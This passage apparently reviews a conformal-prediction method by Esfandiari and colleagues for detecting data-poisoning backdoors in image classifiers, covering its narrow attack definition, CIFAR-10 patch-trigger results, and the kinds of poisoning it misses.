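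This rarely happens without poisoning. If each set contains the correct label with 95% probability, both contain it at least 90% of the time, and then they overlap. (The paper's formula gives 90.25%, but it assumes independence, which is doubtful when both sets concern the same input.)

The proof relies on a narrow definition of an effective attack. The attacker adds a signal to an input to get a particular wrong label. The attack counts as effective only if the prediction set from clean data excludes that label and the set from poisoned data contains only that label. Two such sets, for example {ship} and {truck}, can't overlap, so detection follows almost directly from the definition.

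An attack can meet this definition and still preserve accuracy on clean images. With a small patch added to 1% of CIFAR-10 training images and their labels changed, the model's accuracy on clean images was 93.28%, compared with 93.35% without poison, and it always gave patched images the attacker's label. The test missed 1.2% to 1.4% of patched images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It also worked against a clean-label attack on single, unaltered test images, with 9% missed and 3% false alarms.

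An attack that changes a secondary property without changing labels does not meet the definition. If poisoning lowers a model's confidence, the prediction set for a ship might grow from {ship} to {ship, truck}. The test does not detect this change because both sets contain "ship". An attack that changes only saliency maps could leave the two sets identical.

The test might detect an attack on robustness if the defender ran it on adversarially perturbed images, where the clean and poisoned models' predictions are more likely to differ. Esfandiari and colleagues didn't try this.
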